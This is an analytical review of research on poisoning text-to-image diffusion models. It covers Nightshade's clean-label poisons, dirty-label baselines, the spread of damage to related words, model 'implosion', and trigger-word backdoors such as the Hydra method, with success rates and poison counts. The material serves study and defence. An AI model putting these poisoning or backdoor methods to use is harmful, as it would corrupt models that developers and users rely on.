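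The loss is therefore low only if the prediction is close to the cat-like latent z. The denoiser learns little about the word "dog" from steps with light noise, because it can restore the latent without using the caption. Under heavy noise, a model already trained on images of dogs predicts something dog-like, which is far from z, and the weight update moves its next prediction for "dog" towards the cat.

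Clean dog pictures shift the denoiser's guess back toward dogs. If 82% of the latents captioned "dog" are dog-like and 18% are cat-like, the best guess under heavy noise is a blend in those proportions. As the noise falls, the latent comes to resemble one animal more than the other, and the later guesses follow it, so the finished picture shows one animal rather than a blend. A denoiser that had learned this data perfectly would draw a cat for the prompt "dog" about 18% of the time.

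### Concept sparsity

The number of clean pictures that counteract the poison depends on the word, but they are always a small part of the training set. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-pair subset of LAION-5B. Over 92% of the nouns appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures each, a property the team calls concept sparsity. Even words that people often use in prompts can be rare in captions. "Night" appears in 0.22% of them, "dragon" in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%.

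A picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model something about dogs. The team therefore made a second count that included nouns with similar meanings, judged by the distance between their vectors in CLIP's text encoder. This count raises the share for "neon" from 0.024% to 0.93% but leaves "fantasy" almost unchanged, at 0.047%. More than 92% of the nouns still each account for less than 0.2% of the pictures. In a test on 15 objects, sparser concepts were easier to poison, and the second count predicted the difficulty of poisoning better than the first.

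The paper's abstract puts the number of training pictures per concept in the thousands, but its percentages imply far more. In a set of 600 million pictures, 0.04% is 240,000, and "dog", at 0.1%, has about 600,000. A concept can therefore be a small share of the data and still have a large number of pictures.

### How many poisoned pictures the attack needed

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) in the small model they trained from scratch and the three larger ones they updated. They generated 1,000 pictures for each poisoned concept from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a dog". The attack success rate is the share of these pictures that a CLIP classifier assigned to the wrong concept. For clean models, this rate was as high as 8%. The team also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described each picture on a five-point scale, and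 counted the two lowest ratings as successful attacks.

Their baseline was the simpler dirty-label attack. In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean pictures against it.

| Attack | Training | Poisoned pictures | Success by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | From scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Dirty-label | From scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Dirty-label | Continued | 750 | 85% |
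| Dirty-label | Continued | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Nightshade | Both | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | Both | 200 | Over 84% |

People generally rated the attacks as more successful than the classifier did, and put the success rates of the two from-scratch dirty-label attacks at 82% and 98%. The dirty-label attack corrupted styles more easily than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it.

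After training on 200 Nightshade pictures, Stable Diffusion XL failed on about 90% of prompts, even when the prompts put the concept in a new setting, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on prompts of over 30 words. Pictures that showed the right concept were often incoherent. One dog, for example, had six legs. Participants judged only 40% of these "correct" pictures usable after 25 Nightshade pictures, and 20% after 50.

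The damage also lasted. After poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures, the team trained it on another 200,000 clean pairs, and the attack success rate was still 84%.

The team tested how clean data affects the attack by adding clean pictures of a concept and related concepts to the from-scratch training set. The number of poisons needed for 90% success grew linearly with the number of clean pictures, averaging about 2% of it. This doesn't quite fit the other results, since 2% of 2,260 pictures is 45, and 50 poisons achieved only 70–80% success. The line may not pass through zero, in which case a concept with few clean pictures would need more than 2%.

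### Why the damage exceeds the poison's share

In the from-scratch dirty-label test, 500 poisons made up 18% of the concept's pictures, alongside about 2,260 clean ones. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would draw the wrong concept 18% of the time, but the measured failure rate was 77%. Nightshade's result is even more surprising, because 50 poisons are only 2% of the concept's pictures.

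Part of the gap comes from the metric, which counts every failure to show a dog, whether or not the picture shows a cat. A clean model's 8% failure rate would raise the expected figure from 18% to about 25%. Poisoning could also make a model draw malformed dogs that the classifier takes for something else, but that can't be the main explanation everywhere. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a later paper from the Nightshade laboratory, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with poison making up 1% of the data. Only 12% of the pictures for the poisoned concept matched the prompt, but 92% passed a test of visual quality, so most were good pictures of the wrong thing.

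The 18% may also be too low. The 2,260 pictures are associated with a concept by meaning, and many of their captions may not contain the word itself. In LAION, the captions that contain "neon" number under 3% of those associated with it, while for "fantasy" the figure is 85%. If only 149 of the 2,260 pictures fully counterbalanced the poison, 500 poisons would make up 77% of the total. The true number is probably higher than 149, because "puppy" pictures also help to teach "dog". Even with only 149, Nightshade's 50 pictures would make up just 25% of the total.

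The continued-training results are easier to reconcile with the poison's share. The pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept, or 0.16% of a set of 600 million. At the same rate, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 164. Adding 750 dirty-label pictures would then make 82% of the concept's pictures in the update wrong, close to the measured 85%. With 50,000 pairs, the update size given in the paper's appendix, the share would be 90%. The 986,000 earlier pictures count for less because the model is no longer training on them. They still have some influence, since 500 dirty-label poisons had only a weak effect on Stable Diffusion XL's pictures, even though they would have made up about three quarters of the concept's pictures in the larger update. Nightshade remains the exception, because 50 poisons achieved 70–80% when they would be only 23% of the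 concept's pictures in the larger update, or 38% in the smaller one.

A different kind of poisoning experiment gives a cleaner comparison. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on small sets of labelled photographs. They chose a target class, such as garbage trucks, then stamped a small black-and-white square on some pictures from the other classes and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They then generated 1,000 pictures with that caption and counted how many showed the wrong object and how many contained the square.

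If N_t is the number of real target pictures, N_o the number of pictures in other classes and p the fraction of those that the attacker alters, the poisoned share of the target's pictures is

p · N_o / (p · N_o + N_t)

For ten equal classes and p = 10%, this is 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. The results for two datasets, one with ten classes (ImageNette) and one with fifteen (Caltech15), were:

| Dataset and p | Poisoned share of the target's pictures | Generated: wrong object with square | Generated: any object with square |
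|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 94.0% |

Pan and colleagues call the excess in the last column trigger amplification. Most of it is the square appearing on correctly drawn objects, although no real garbage truck in the training set had one. The wrong objects exceeded their share by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Content was therefore amplified in these tests, but by much too little to turn 18% into 77%.

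Ding and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each poisoned class had 5,000 correct pictures and 3,000 mislabelled ones, so 37.5% of its pictures were poisoned. Allowing for the clean model's own errors, about 40% of the generated pictures should have been wrong. The failure rate was lower than that with two poisoned classes (20%), but higher with six (66%) and with all ten (57%). Ding and colleagues warn that accuracy varies a lot between classes.

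Shan and colleagues attribute Nightshade's strength to the consistency of its pictures, whose effects on the weights cancel out less than those of varied clean pictures. Jeong and Lee (2025) report in *Dominating vs. Dominated* that when a prompt names several things, one word often suppresses the others, and that this interference is worse when the training pictures are less varied. It occurs within a single prompt, so it supports the explanation only loosely.

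Consistent examples can influence the output out of proportion to their number only while training is incomplete, because the model learns their common pattern sooner. A denoiser that fitted its data perfectly would produce varied dogs and uniform cats in proportion to their numbers in the training set. The from-scratch model trained for eight days on a single A100, and it may have been far from a perfect fit even though its clean version produced recognisable objects. Pan and colleagues' models went through their small training sets 50 times, and further training did not strengthen the poison. Their near-proportional results fit this explanation, but the two experiments differ in many other ways. The explanation also works less well for the dirty-label baseline, because nobody had chosen its pictures and captions for uniformity.

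Guidance at sampling could also change the proportions. Most generators run the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference by a weight w. In an idealised model, the chance of producing a picture x for a caption c is then proportional to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(w − 1)

The second factor favours pictures that rarely appear with any other caption, so guidance should weaken a dirty-label attack. Suppose the training set contains 2,260 correctly captioned pictures of cats and 500 captioned "dog". Only 18% of the cat pictures have the caption "dog", while nearly all the dog pictures do. At w = 7.5, the setting in Ding and colleagues' experiments, guidance would reduce the odds of generating a cat by a factor of more than 60,000.

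Nightshade might avoid this penalty if its perturbations leave a pattern in the latents that no other cat image has, because that pattern would appear only with "dog" captions. Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance put the square into more pictures, though it mattered less than the number of poisons. On CIFAR-10, a more random sampling method produced 17.1% fewer images of the wrong object containing the square.

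The puzzle is smaller than the comparison of 18% with 77% suggests. The right count of competing pictures is uncertain, but in continued training it is small enough to explain most of the dirty-label results. It does not explain Nightshade's success with 50 pictures, which seems most likely to come from consistent poison pictures combined with incomplete training. Nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could vary how uniform the poisons are while keeping their number fixed, train for different lengths of time, and report how often the model draws the destination concept rather than how often it fails in any way.

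### From one word to its neighbours

Ordinary users can't avoid a poisoned word by choosing a synonym. Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and then prompted it with other concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's space:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisons | Success with 300 poisons |
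|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The nearest concepts are mostly synonyms and closely related terms, such as "puppy" and "husky" for "dog". The 5% rate for distant concepts is no higher than the failure rate of a clean model, so a single attack does not affect most of the vocabulary.

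This pattern follows from how a caption enters the denoiser. Cross-attention multiplies the caption's vector c by a matrix of weights W, and the result influences what the denoiser draws. In a simplified version with one vector per caption, a training step on a poisoned pair changes the matrix by g·cᵀ, where g depends on the error. For another word with the vector c′, the output then changes by

(g · cᵀ) c′ = g · (c · c′)

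The size of the change depends on the dot product c · c′. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the second word receives 90% of the correction meant for the first. A word whose vector is at right angles to c receives none. Real denoisers have many cross-attention layers with other operations between them, so this is only the first-order effect.

Cross-attention maps show which regions of a generated picture each word in the prompt influenced most. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "hat" towards "banana" in Stable Diffusion 2, the map for "hat" outlined a banana. Ding and colleagues poisoned "bird" towards "chandelier" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the map for "bird" outlined the chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" instead, "bird" still produced a bird, and its map highlighted the bird. The maps show that the poisoned word itself produces the new object. They can't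 show how the word came to do so, since any poison that redirected the word would give a similar map.

Distance between words explains only part of the spread. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled images for prompts requesting paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even though the prompts didn't mention fantasy. In a larger test, Shan and colleagues poisoned art styles and then used prompts that named only artists known for those styles. With 200 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four models. Perhaps a model uses many of the same internal features for an artist's name and the artist's style, so damage to one affects the other.

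An attacker can also deliberately widen the spread by choosing captions from a broader range of related meanings, without requiring the exact word. When the team did this, success at distances of 3 to 6 rose from 69% to 78% with 100 poisons, while success on the poisoned concept fell by about one percentage point.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of spread in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, where they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on hateful memes captioned "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". Twenty pictures were enough to make the targeted prompt produce the memes in every case, and five were enough in some. Other prompts also began to produce the memes, and the effect was stronger for prompts closer in meaning to the targeted one. The attacker here controls the whole fine-tuning run, so the small numbers aren't comparable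 with Nightshade's, and the captions are plainly false.

To hide their attack, Wu and colleagues tried to limit its spread to other prompts by also training on correct pictures for one related prompt. For one meme, this cut the increase in FID by 82%. It also protected other prompts close to the corrected one, which suggests that correct associations spread between related words as wrong ones do.

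### When the whole model fails

Poisoning many concepts at once worsens the pictures generated from prompts that nobody targeted. Shan and colleagues chose nouns at random, added 100 Nightshade pictures for each, and used FID, a score where lower is better, to measure the quality of 20,000 pictures generated from ordinary prompts.

| Concepts poisoned | FID, Stable Diffusion XL | FID, model trained from scratch |
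|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | 44.2 |

For comparison, a generator from 2017 scores 35.5 and random noise scores 49.4. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL produced visibly worse pictures even for prompts as general as "a person", and with 500 or more, its output looked like noise.

The 250 attacks that the team calls a moderate number add up to 25,000 pictures. That is a fifth of the training data when added to 100,000 clean pairs, and a third when added to 50,000. The from-scratch model is better evidence that a smaller share can do serious harm. Its FID doubled even though the poisoned pictures for 500 concepts made up only about 5% of its training data, or 50,000 pictures added to a million clean pairs.

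Ding and colleagues call this collapse model implosion and offer a theory of it. They treat the job of cross-attention as matching a map of captions to a map of pictures, and they define a number, alignment difficulty, for how hard a training set makes that job. For N pairs of a picture x_i and a caption y_i,

AD = (α/N) Σ_i D(x_i, y_i) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σ_{i,k} |D_img(x_i, x_k) − D_txt(y_i, y_k)|

In the first term, D measures how badly a picture fits its own caption. The second term compares every pair of training examples and grows when two pictures are alike but their captions differ, or the other way round. All the distances come from CLIP and run from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the first term dominates.

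One poisoned concept barely changes the total difficulty, and the model learns the false association as easily as a true one. The team proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts if each has the same number of poisoned pairs. They conjecture that beyond some point the associations become too complicated for the model to learn, and it falls back on averages of many unrelated pictures, which contain little recognisable content. This would explain why images for untargeted words also get worse, since the associations of those words are entangled with the poisoned ones.

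To test the theory, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned pairs per concept. They counted a generated picture as accurate if its CLIP score against the prompt passed a threshold that 90% of a clean model's pictures meet.

| Training data | Alignment difficulty | Accurate pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.441 | 90% |
| Clean-label, 100 concepts | 0.446 | 73% |
| Clean-label, 500 concepts | 0.465 | 57% |
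| Dirty-label, 100 concepts | 0.470 | 65% |
| Dirty-label, 500 concepts | 0.592 | 36% |

Within each type of poison, accuracy falls as the difficulty rises. The cross-attention maps also became scattered noise, and in prompts with two objects the maps for the two words became nearly the same. But the difficulty measure is less reliable for comparing the two types. Clean-label poisoning of 500 concepts has a slightly lower difficulty than dirty-label poisoning of 100, yet it did more damage. This is probably because the measure relies on CLIP, which places a perturbed dog photograph closer to its caption than the generator's own encoder does. The measure would then underestimate how contradictory clean-label poison is to the denoiser.

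Each added concept also brought 40 more poisons, so this table can't separate the effect of the number of concepts from that of the total amount of poison. An experiment that varied the number of concepts while keeping the total fixed would separate them.

The number of classes also seems to affect whether the model collapses. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the model didn't collapse when eight were poisoned, and the clean classes were still 87% accurate. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it collapsed once more than 50 were poisoned. The choice of base model matters too. After dirty-label poisoning of 100 concepts, many of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder, which its developers had tuned on high-quality pictures, can't turn meaningless latents into anything useful.

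A poisoned model recovers slowly when it is trained on clean data. The team trained the model that had 500 clean-label poisoned concepts on 30,000 more clean pairs, and its accuracy rose from 57% to only 73%. They recommend going back to a copy from before the attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, build on this account but aim to prevent the collapse. They study attackers who plant many backdoors in a shared model, each using a rare trigger word to redirect a particular concept. They find that these backdoors can conflict when one word has several incompatible targets, or when the attention for different poisoned concepts falls on the same regions of a picture. Their method chooses trigger words that interfere little with each other and includes clean examples in training. With eight attackers and 500 redirected concepts, it reaches about 95% success, and the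 model still generates good images from ordinary prompts.

If a model can hold 500 false associations without collapsing, their number alone can't exceed its capacity. Contradictory associations are a more plausible cause of collapse. In the Hydra method, "dog" keeps its normal meaning unless the trigger is present, whereas Nightshade gives the same word two meanings without any cue for which one applies. The comparison is imperfect because Hydra's attackers have full access to the model's weights and design the training themselves.

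### Retests and newer generators

No one seems to have independently replicated Nightshade's success rates or tested it as a poison for a base model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest generator in these experiments is Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023. Many later models use a transformer denoiser and are trained by flow matching on long machine-written captions. Any of these differences could change how many poisons an attacker needs.

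In the closest thing to a retest, which comes from the same laboratory, small doses worked less well. Ding and colleagues used Nightshade's released code to poison 100 concepts with 40 pictures each. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still drew the poisoned concepts accurately 81% of the time, compared with 72% for concepts they had left alone. Forty pictures therefore did little to redirect the targeted concepts, although the original paper reports 70–80% success with 50. Their accuracy threshold may be more lenient than a classifier that has to choose among 91 objects, and the base model was different. Even so, the result is a reason to treat the 50-picture figure with caution. Their single-concept test, which used a stronger dose of 1% of the data, did reproduce the main effect.

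Outside that laboratory, Lee and colleagues' 2025 fine-tuning experiment supports the basic mechanism, but it used a variant with a different visibility limit. Chen and colleagues included Nightshade among seven baselines in 2026, but they tested poisoned add-ons, not a base model trained on scraped pictures. Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label backdoor on Stable Diffusion, and none of the generated pictures showed the wrong object. But its perturbations were designed to mislead an image classifier, so the result isn't a failed replication of Nightshade.

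Other recent attacks use parts of the same idea. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies clean-label feature collisions to the stage where developers tune a generator to human preferences. The attacker submits two pictures for people to compare, and the better-looking one contains hidden features of an unwanted concept. Annotators who honestly prefer that picture train the reward model to favour the concept. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons a generator so that it adds a logo to its pictures without any trigger in the prompt, and measures how often the logo appears. Neither paper tests whether perturbed dog photographs can still change what a current model draws for "dog".

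## Whether closeness in latent space causes the damage

Nightshade's inventors designed it around closeness in feature space, and the usual explanation of how it works is a short argument:

1. The perturbation moves the dog photograph's latent so far towards a cat's that the latent now contains a cat.
2. The denoiser learns to draw whatever its training latents contain.
3. A model that trains on enough of these latents with the caption "dog" therefore comes to draw cats for "dog".

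If a poisoned latent matched a cat's exactly (r = 0), it would be hard to dispute that closeness causes the damage. But real perturbations leave some distance, so a latent can move closer to a cat's without containing anything that the decoder would draw as a cat. The denoiser might also learn something else from it, such as a texture that all the poisoned latents share.

The kind of damage also matters. Perturbations that aim at no anchor can ruin a model too, so a model that merely stops drawing dogs gives the argument little support, much less than one that draws cats when asked for dogs.

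### Pictures that decode to something else

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, came closest to testing the argument directly. They wanted to show that a model can learn a copyrighted picture from training data in which an auditor would never see it. Their program starts from a base picture that looks different from the copyrighted target and adjusts it to minimise

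α · D₁(base, disguise) + D₂(F(target), F(disguise))

D₁ measures the visible change, using a version of SSIM and the average pixel difference. D₂ is the straight-line distance between latents, and α sets the weight given to the visible change. The search is much like Nightshade's but runs for up to 100,000 steps instead of 500. The purpose differs too, since Lu and colleagues wanted the model to reproduce one particular picture.

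They first hid the letter "A". The targets were four photographs of a water bottle with the letter added, and the bases were the same photographs without it. After they trained a new word on the four disguises by textual inversion, prompts with that word produced the "A". They used the same method to hide three of Van Gogh's sunflower paintings, and then the style of *The Starry Night* in watercolour versions of the same scenes. When they trained on the unaltered base pictures instead, the new word did not reproduce the targets.

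To check what the latents contained, they passed them to the decoder. Decoding the latent of an ordinary picture gives back nearly the same picture, but the disguises came back with the letter, the sunflowers or the Van Gogh style showing. The team measured the difference between each picture and its own reconstruction with the same formula as D₁:

| Hidden in the disguise | Disguises | Unaltered base pictures |
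|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| Sunflowers | 0.163 | 0.026 |
| Style | 0.267 | 0.055 |

A hundred ordinary photographs averaged 0.066, so the letter disguises barely stand out by this measure. A threshold low enough to catch all the disguises would also flag 42 of the hundred photographs.

Three further results link what textual inversion learns to the disguise's latent. When the team raised α, the disguises looked more like their bases, their latents matched the targets less well, and textual inversion became less likely to learn the hidden content. Mirroring the disguises had a similar effect. It keeps all the pixel changes, but the encoder may respond to them differently. Textual inversion still learned something like the letter from a mirrored disguise, but it struggled with harder content until the team made disguises whose latents matched in both orientations.

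The remaining result is almost an ablation. Lu and colleagues tried to defeat their own decoding check by adding a term that made each disguise decode to itself. The decoder then showed no letter, and textual inversion no longer learned one, even though the search had still perturbed the pictures and tried to match the letter's latent. The extra term may also have made the perturbations weaker or less regular, so this result doesn't completely rule out that the model had been learning some other feature of them.

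Textual inversion doesn't train the denoiser, so the team also used DreamBooth, which does, and it too reproduced the hidden pictures. They also continued training a face generator on 1,000 clean faces and 20 copies each of five disguised ones. The hidden letter appeared in 3 of 20 generated faces. Disguised faces made up one eleventh of this training set, so a model that matched its training data would draw the letter in 1.8 of 20 faces on average. Chance could easily explain the difference, so this result is no evidence that disguised latents have more influence than their share.

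These experiments are good evidence that a model learns what its latents contain. They are weaker evidence that a lightly perturbed dog photograph has a latent containing a cat, because none of the clear successes hid a picture inside an unrelated one. The bottle photographs differed from their targets only in the letter. The sunflower disguises were line drawings of houses over blurred copies of the paintings, and the method failed when the background was white. For DreamBooth, the bases were noisy copies of the targets. When the team tried a random photograph as the base for a Van Gogh-style picture, the model learned part of the style but lost the picture's structure.

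A dog photograph paired with a cat anchor is more like the cases that had poor results. Nobody seems to have published the ratio r, or a decoded latent, for Nightshade's own pictures. Either would be easy to produce and would show directly how much of the cat ends up in the latent.

### Changing or removing the encoder

If the encoder turns small pixel changes into large latent changes, a model without an encoder should be hard to disturb. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested this for editing. They computed perturbations separately for each model, aiming to maximise the error in its noise prediction. They then edited the perturbed pictures with SDEdit, a method that adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it. The table gives the FID of the edited pictures (lower is better):

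| Model | Type | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, stage I | Pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, stage II | Pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The models and test pictures differ, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Even the smallest perturbation did far more harm to the latent models than the largest did to the pixel-space ones. The pixel-space models did show some effect, with the SSIM between Guided Diffusion's edits and the original pictures falling from 0.66 to 0.57 at the highest limit. Stronger attacks, including one that works through the whole editing process, failed on them too.

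In Xue and Chen's explanation, a pixel-space denoiser receives the perturbation at its original small size, mixed with random noise that it has been trained to remove. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the differences between clean and perturbed inputs grew large partway through the second half of such a denoiser but mostly faded before the output. They suspect that the differences fade because some connections carry early signals directly to later layers.

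All of this concerns editing with models that are already trained, and training can be more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues found that, in latent models, perturbed pictures harmed MasaCtrl, an editing method that needs no training, less than they harmed a model trained on them.

The hardened encoder from Lee and colleagues provides evidence about training. They made it by repeatedly searching for the perturbation, up to 8/255, that most degraded a picture's reconstruction, then adjusting the encoder so that the unchanged decoder would still rebuild the clean picture. Another term in the loss kept the latents of clean pictures close to the original encoder's, so an existing denoiser could still use them.

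In fine-tuning tests with 10,000 pictures, the hardened encoder kept the success of Nightshade-style poison low even when 100 poisoned pictures had changes of 15/255, nearly twice the limit used in hardening. It also made edits of protected pictures more like edits of unprotected ones. The FID between the two fell from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze.

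The training result doesn't show which part of the encoder's response matters, because a hardened encoder suppresses any unusual change to the latent, whether the change resembles a cat or is only a strange texture. Lee and colleagues also counted an attack as successful when CLIP rated the generated picture a poor match for its prompt, so for the prompt "cake", a ruined cake would count as much as a car. One of their examples does show a poisoned model drawing a car for that prompt.

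Yang and colleagues took the encoder out of the attack in a different way, by changing the latents directly, without using its gradients, to increase the denoiser's training error. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the changed latents with DreamBooth. The attack did much less damage than the usual one on pixels, but a tight limit on the latent changes could also explain this, so the comparison isn't conclusive about the encoder. The fine-tuned model's pictures are more useful evidence. The changed latents decoded to pictures with an odd shift in style, and the model's own pictures looked almost the same.

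This agrees with Lu and colleagues' results. In both studies, decoding the training latents predicted well what the model would learn, whether the latents contained a hidden target or only a change of style. Both studies rely mainly on example pictures, and in most of these tests the altered examples were the entire training set. A word like "dog" is a harder case because the model already knows it and clean pictures keep reinforcing it.

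### Glaze's pictures as poison

Before settling on Nightshade's design, Shan and colleagues tried to poison models with existing tools that shift a picture's features. One of these tools, Glaze, needed 800 pictures for a successful attack, about as many as an attack that only attaches wrong captions. Nightshade has a strong effect with 50 to 100 pictures.

Glaze also moves a picture close to a target in feature space, but even a perfectly disguised picture would work only as well as poison as an ordinary cat picture with the same caption. The Glaze result is therefore consistent with the idea that the shift carries the wrong content into the model. It contradicts only the stronger idea that the shift is what makes Nightshade so efficient.

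However, Glaze normally targets the same picture repainted in another style, so the latent of a Glazed dog picture should still represent a dog. If the team kept that kind of target when attacking objects, closeness to it can't explain why the model stopped drawing dogs. The result means what it seems to only if they used pictures of another object as targets, and their brief description of the test doesn't make clear which kind they used.

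### The DeepFloyd result

The DeepFloyd results conflict more seriously with the idea that closeness in latent space causes the damage. After training on 200 Nightshade pictures made with DeepFloyd itself, the model failed on 90% of prompts for the poisoned concept. It also failed on 90% when Shan and colleagues made the poison with Stable Diffusion XL, and on 86% when they used Stable Diffusion 2. But DeepFloyd has no encoder, so closeness in Stable Diffusion XL's latent space shouldn't matter to it.

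Poisoning with openly wrong captions would be expected to work, because the training pictures captioned "dog" would really show cats. With Nightshade, DeepFloyd should instead receive dog photographs with faint changes and the caption "dog". Its first stage, which determines what the picture shows, generates only 64×64 pixels. Shrinking a 512×512 photograph to that size by simple averaging merges each 8×8 block into one pixel, which would cancel most of a fine-grained perturbation. Whatever remained should teach the model to draw slightly blemished dogs.

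CLIP mislabelling those blemished dogs cannot explain the 90% either. CLIP judged whether the generated pictures showed the right concept, and the team's tests of possible defences found that models of this type mostly still recognise what Nightshade's training photographs show. If a pixel-space model reproduced those photographs faithfully, CLIP would therefore label its pictures "dog", and the measured failure rate would stay close to a clean model's, which is below 8%.

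Xue and Chen found that perturbations barely affected DeepFloyd, but they tested editing, so their result doesn't directly contradict Nightshade's. A more basic problem is that the 90% figure conflicts with any explanation in which a model learns to draw what its training inputs contain, including one in which it learns the perturbation's texture.

Perhaps the training set-up differed from the obvious one in a way the published description doesn't make clear, or perhaps pixel-space models have an unidentified weakness. Repeating the experiment on DeepFloyd with the same poison, and with ordinary photographs of the same concept as a control, would be more informative than further speculation. The result is a reason to be less confident in the causal argument, but it seems too isolated to outweigh the direct evidence from latent models.

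### What a detector's features can show

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* appears to reject the claim that the poisoned latent contains a cat, concluding that Glaze and Nightshade cause "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". In a later workshop version of the work, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma write "semantic displacement" instead of "semantic dislocation".

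The conclusion comes from nine original pictures and three versions of each, treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both, for a total of 36. The team ran them through LightShed, a network that detects and removes the perturbations these tools add, and plotted the features from one of its layers with t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that neighbours stay together. The four versions of each picture formed a cluster, and within the clusters the Nightshade versions lay apart from the clean ones.

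These features come from a detector, though, and the causal argument concerns the generator's encoder. The plot also contained no pictures of the destination concepts, so it couldn't have shown a Nightshade picture moving towards its anchor. And because t-SNE mainly preserves neighbourhoods, distances in the plot are weak evidence of how far anything moved. Repeating the analysis with Stable Diffusion's encoder and the anchors included would be informative.

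Martin and colleagues also report that the perturbations follow the shapes in the picture. One of their two arguments for this doesn't work. They blacked out one patch of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the perturbed picture. Within the blacked-out patch, that difference is the brightness of the perturbed picture, and outside the patch it is the perturbation, which is much smaller. The resulting maps therefore mostly show where the picture is bright. In their frequency analysis, which doesn't have this problem, the perturbations changed a picture's spectrum mainly along directions that were already strong in it.

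The separation between clean and Nightshade pictures within each cluster may be the most relevant finding. It suggests that Nightshade leaves a recognisable trace across different pictures, and a generator could learn that shared trace.

### Learning the perturbation instead of the cat

The main rival explanation is that the model learns a shortcut, meaning a regularity the trainer didn't want it to learn. Networks in training tend to pick up whatever regularity reduces their error most easily. If every poisoned "dog" picture has the same kind of texture in its latent, the model may associate the word with that texture. Closeness to a cat would then be a side effect of how the attacker made the texture.

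The most detailed evidence for something like this concerns textual inversion. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, wanted to see which parts of a picture a newly learned word responds to. At each location in the latent, they calculated

S = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c′)‖²

where c comes from the caption, and c′ comes from the same caption after they replaced one word's vector with a random word's. S is large wherever the denoiser's prediction depends on that word.

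The new word's map highlighted the object after training on clean pictures, but was noisy and spread far beyond the object after training on perturbed ones. With clean pictures, the training error fell inside the object's outline and changed little elsewhere, whereas with perturbed pictures it fell by the same proportion inside and outside. Training on perturbed pictures had evidently tied the word to something that covered the whole picture.

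The team tried two changes to training that bear on what this something was. One was to train only at heavy noise (timesteps of 600 or more out of 1,000). The other was to count only the error within the object's outline. They then measured how closely the generated pictures resembled clean photographs of the object, using features from DINOv2:

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Heavy noise only | Error inside the object only |
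|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AdvDM | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| AdvDM with a shortcut calculation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The encoder attack moves each latent towards a fixed target picture, as PhotoGuard and Nightshade do. AdvDM has no target and is designed only to increase the denoiser's error, yet it reduced the similarity just as much. An attacker who only wants to stop a model from learning an object therefore doesn't need to bring the latents close to a chosen picture.

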